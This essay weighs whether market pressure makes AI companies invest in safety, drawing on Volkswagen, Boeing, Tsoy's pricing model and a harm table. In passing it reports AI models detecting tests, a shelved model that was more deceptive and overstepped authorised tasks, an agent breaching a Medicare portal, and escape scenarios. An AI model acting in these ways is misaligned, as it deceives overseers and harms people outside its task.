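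Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid competing at the expense of safety because laws, lawsuits and buyers already make them bear more of the losses from failure than AI companies do. The history of medicines supports this, since companies sold untested drugs until the law required testing. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies have weaker incentives to make their products safe, because customers cannot inspect a complex model and its developers may not be able to measure its risks either. A company can also move to another country to escape a national rule. They wrote in 2019, when hardly any rules dealt specifically with AI.

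Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, deny that reckless companies lose out. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they point to Boeing, which is still one of the two dominant airliner makers after the 737 MAX crashes, and to Volkswagen. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, and the next year Volkswagen sold more cars than any other company.

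These cases refute the idea that the market reliably removes companies that cut corners, but they don't show that cutting corners is profitable. Boeing lost more than $20 billion and fell behind Airbus in deliveries. Two famous survivors are also a poor sample, because people forget the companies that disappeared. Volkswagen's fraud mostly harmed people who breathed the exhaust, so its customers had less reason to leave than if the cars had been dangerous to drive.

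Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger point that customers can choose only among the companies that exist, so a company can win by being safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough. They say that Anthropic, an AI company with a reputation for caution, benefits from being compared with other AI companies instead of with a normal industry. Being less safe than necessary matters a great deal if every company's product could cause a disaster, but little if the risk is a chatbot giving wrong answers, because a slightly better chatbot is still worth having.

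The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 30 governments and international organisations. It makes a less dramatic case for doubt, based on familiar market failures such as delayed or untraceable harm and pressure to release products quickly. Victims may also struggle to sue, because several companies usually share responsibility for an AI product and much of the evidence about its design is secret. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but there is little evidence yet on whether such voluntary measures last.

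Companies sometimes hold back a product that fails their own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. This is good evidence for the optimists, since customers would not want such a model and OpenAI gave up sales by withholding it. But a few governments have begun to turn voluntary safety commitments into law, and outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI was influenced by customers, regulators or the danger itself.

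### A model of businesses that build on AI

Many people use AI through a business that has built a service on somebody else's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses who pays for safety when one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

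The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency separately over a fee. Each agency can add training of its own before they all compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = *a* + *b* / *N*^β, where *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the added cost of accidents, and β is how quickly training reduces it. *N* is the effective amount of safety training, combining the agency's own training examples, *k*, with the provider's, *n*. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training is less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own business.

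Each agency has a target level of *N* and supplies whatever the provider has not. Suppose β is 1, accidents cost an agency $10 million divided by *N*, and each example costs it $10. Its total cost is lowest at 1,000 examples, when it spends $10,000 on training and loses $10,000 to accidents. If the provider's work is equivalent to 400 examples for the agency, it adds 600. If accidents became four times as expensive, its target would rise to 2,000.

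Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their combined profits.

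With the same numbers, that is about 3% less than the level that would be best for the companies and their customers together, so it is not necessarily too much for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the ideal level is probably higher still. More competitors can also mean less safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

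The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. If it gets half the gain from each bargain, charges a subscription and ρ is 0.5, it does only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit when the agencies are also training the AI themselves. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains separately. In the economic model, the agencies do the missing training, so the only loss is that five agencies pay for work the provider could have done once. In practice, a travel agency could probably teach a chatbot its cancellation rules but not remove its tendency to deceive.

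In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard does not reduce anyone's total investment, though one that is too strict may lead agencies to stop using AI or may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues (2025) modelled a single provider and a single business and found that weak regulation could backfire. Their model treats costs and competition differently from Tsoy's, so such predictions depend heavily on the assumptions.

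The model is a careful version of the optimist case about everyday errors. It assumes that a business loses money when its AI does harm, through a damaged reputation or a regulator's penalties. If customers never find out and no regulator acts, *b* is close to zero and so is the investment. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, so the model is not evidence that competition would prevent them.

### Four kinds of harm

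The seven conditions that make market pressure strong apply very differently to different AI harms. The table gives a rough judgement for each.

| | Errors the customer sees | Harm to third parties | Slow or diffuse harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Software code that does not work | An AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer system | People gradually come to believe more falsehoods | A system escapes control, or helps someone make a biological weapon |
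| Visible | Yes | Often only to the victim | Hardly | Perhaps not until it happens |
| Prompt | Yes | Usually | No | Unknown |
| Traceable to the product | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Uncertain |
| Buyer bears it | Yes | No | Partly | Only a small share |
| Firm knows about it | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Poorly |
| Firm could pay for it | Usually | Usually | Doubtful | No |
| Buyer has an alternative | Yes | Yes, but little reason to switch | Few, if all products are alike | A safer supplier does not protect against the others |
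| Closest industry | Cars, since crash-test ratings | Heavy cars that endanger pedestrians | Cigarettes | Nuclear power |

The record supports the optimists on errors that customers can see. Buyers paid for safer cars once they could compare them, and a company whose AI writes faulty code will lose business to more reliable competitors. But a car model stays much the same for years, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so a good record may belong to a version that is no longer on sale. A car also cannot detect that it is in a crash test, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

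This weakens the argument that customers will weed out dangerous systems by starting with minor tasks. Good behaviour on a minor task is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way when more is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception of this kind as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it as well as cause it.

AI can harm third parties, as a heavy car can harm pedestrians, but police record every pedestrian death, while the victim of an AI agent may not know that anything has happened. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. During those three months, OpenAI's customers could not have reacted to the breach even if they had wanted to. The prime minister called the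 direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Buyers may also accept a risk they think will fall on others. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese AI models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairs called this a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies may have judged correctly that the danger to them was small, but any wider danger to the country would be an external harm.

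Apart from catastrophes, market pressure works least well against slow harm, as cigarettes showed. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models still scored about as well as before on standard tests. Customers may prefer the warmer models, much as smokers preferred light cigarettes that did well on the official machine test.

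Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as their own example of market failure. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, so no company suffers the immediate loss of reputation that follows a car crash. Harm from AI could be easier to study than harm from cigarettes in one respect, because companies keep records of what their systems tell people, and researchers with access to them could look for harm within months. But studies of smoking could compare smokers with people who had never smoked, and soon there may be almost nobody unexposed to AI to serve as a comparison.

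The closest comparison for catastrophic AI risk is nuclear power, where an accident can cost far more than the owner is worth. As with reactors, one company's accident would hurt the others, so AI companies have a reason to inspect one another. But the nuclear industry's own inspection body depended on a regulator with the power to close a plant, and Congress had regulated reactors before any commercial one was running. Three Mile Island also frightened owners into action while doing little harm to public health. Nobody can be sure that a similar warning would come before an AI catastrophe.

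Customers also have little influence over AI that a company does not sell. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable systems internally than they offer to the public. Askell and colleagues write that if AI advanced suddenly, a company might gain more by using its new system to overwhelm competitors than by pleasing buyers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if it did enormous damage first. But they think an AI system that turns on its makers is a speculative danger, and that the best defences are ordinary ones, such as secure computer networks and control over dangerous materials. They may be right, but most of those defences are public goods or products of regulation, so they are not evidence that customers would make AI developers careful.

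### What early regulation could cost

The optimists' best reply is that regulation also has victims, and that nobody counts them. Frazier and Thierer blame Congress for failing to pass two bills in 2017 that would have set national rules for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. They do not attribute all of the more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024 to the bills' failure, but they think earlier adoption of driverless cars would have saved many lives, and they speak of an "invisible graveyard".

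The number of lives saved by 2024 would probably have been small. To prevent even 1% of road deaths, about 400 a year, driverless cars would have to cover at least 1% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. That is 33 billion miles, more than a hundred times what Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026. The technology was also far from ready in 2017, as the death in Arizona the following year showed.

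The argument is much stronger about the future. If driverless cars eventually cover half of all miles and cut deaths on those miles by 80%, they will save about 16,000 American lives a year, and a rule that delays their adoption by a year will result in about that many deaths. Losses of this kind have already happened with medicines and nuclear power. Faster drug approvals appear to have saved more years of life than they took, and closing working reactors led people to burn more coal.

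Early rules can also contain mistakes that are hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because it includes both decisions about people's claims and software that only reads scanned forms. A rule might also hold developers of general models responsible for uses they could not foresee. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that regulation must slow a technology down. Their example is small drones, which spread faster after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. The first airlines wanted federal licensing partly because they expected clear rules to help their industry grow.

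How much a rule burdens a company depends on what it requires. A company that needs permission before every release may lose months each time, while one that must report accidents can keep selling. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, more transparency from developers and protection for whistleblowers, which would give buyers some of the information they lack. Frazier and Thierer are warier of new rules and fear that a patchwork of state laws would let China overtake the United States. But they also want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy. For driverless cars, many of those results are public because regulators made companies report crashes.

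Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. Waiting is reasonable for errors that customers notice and can recover from, since companies and officials can learn from each one. It is much riskier for catastrophes, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself.
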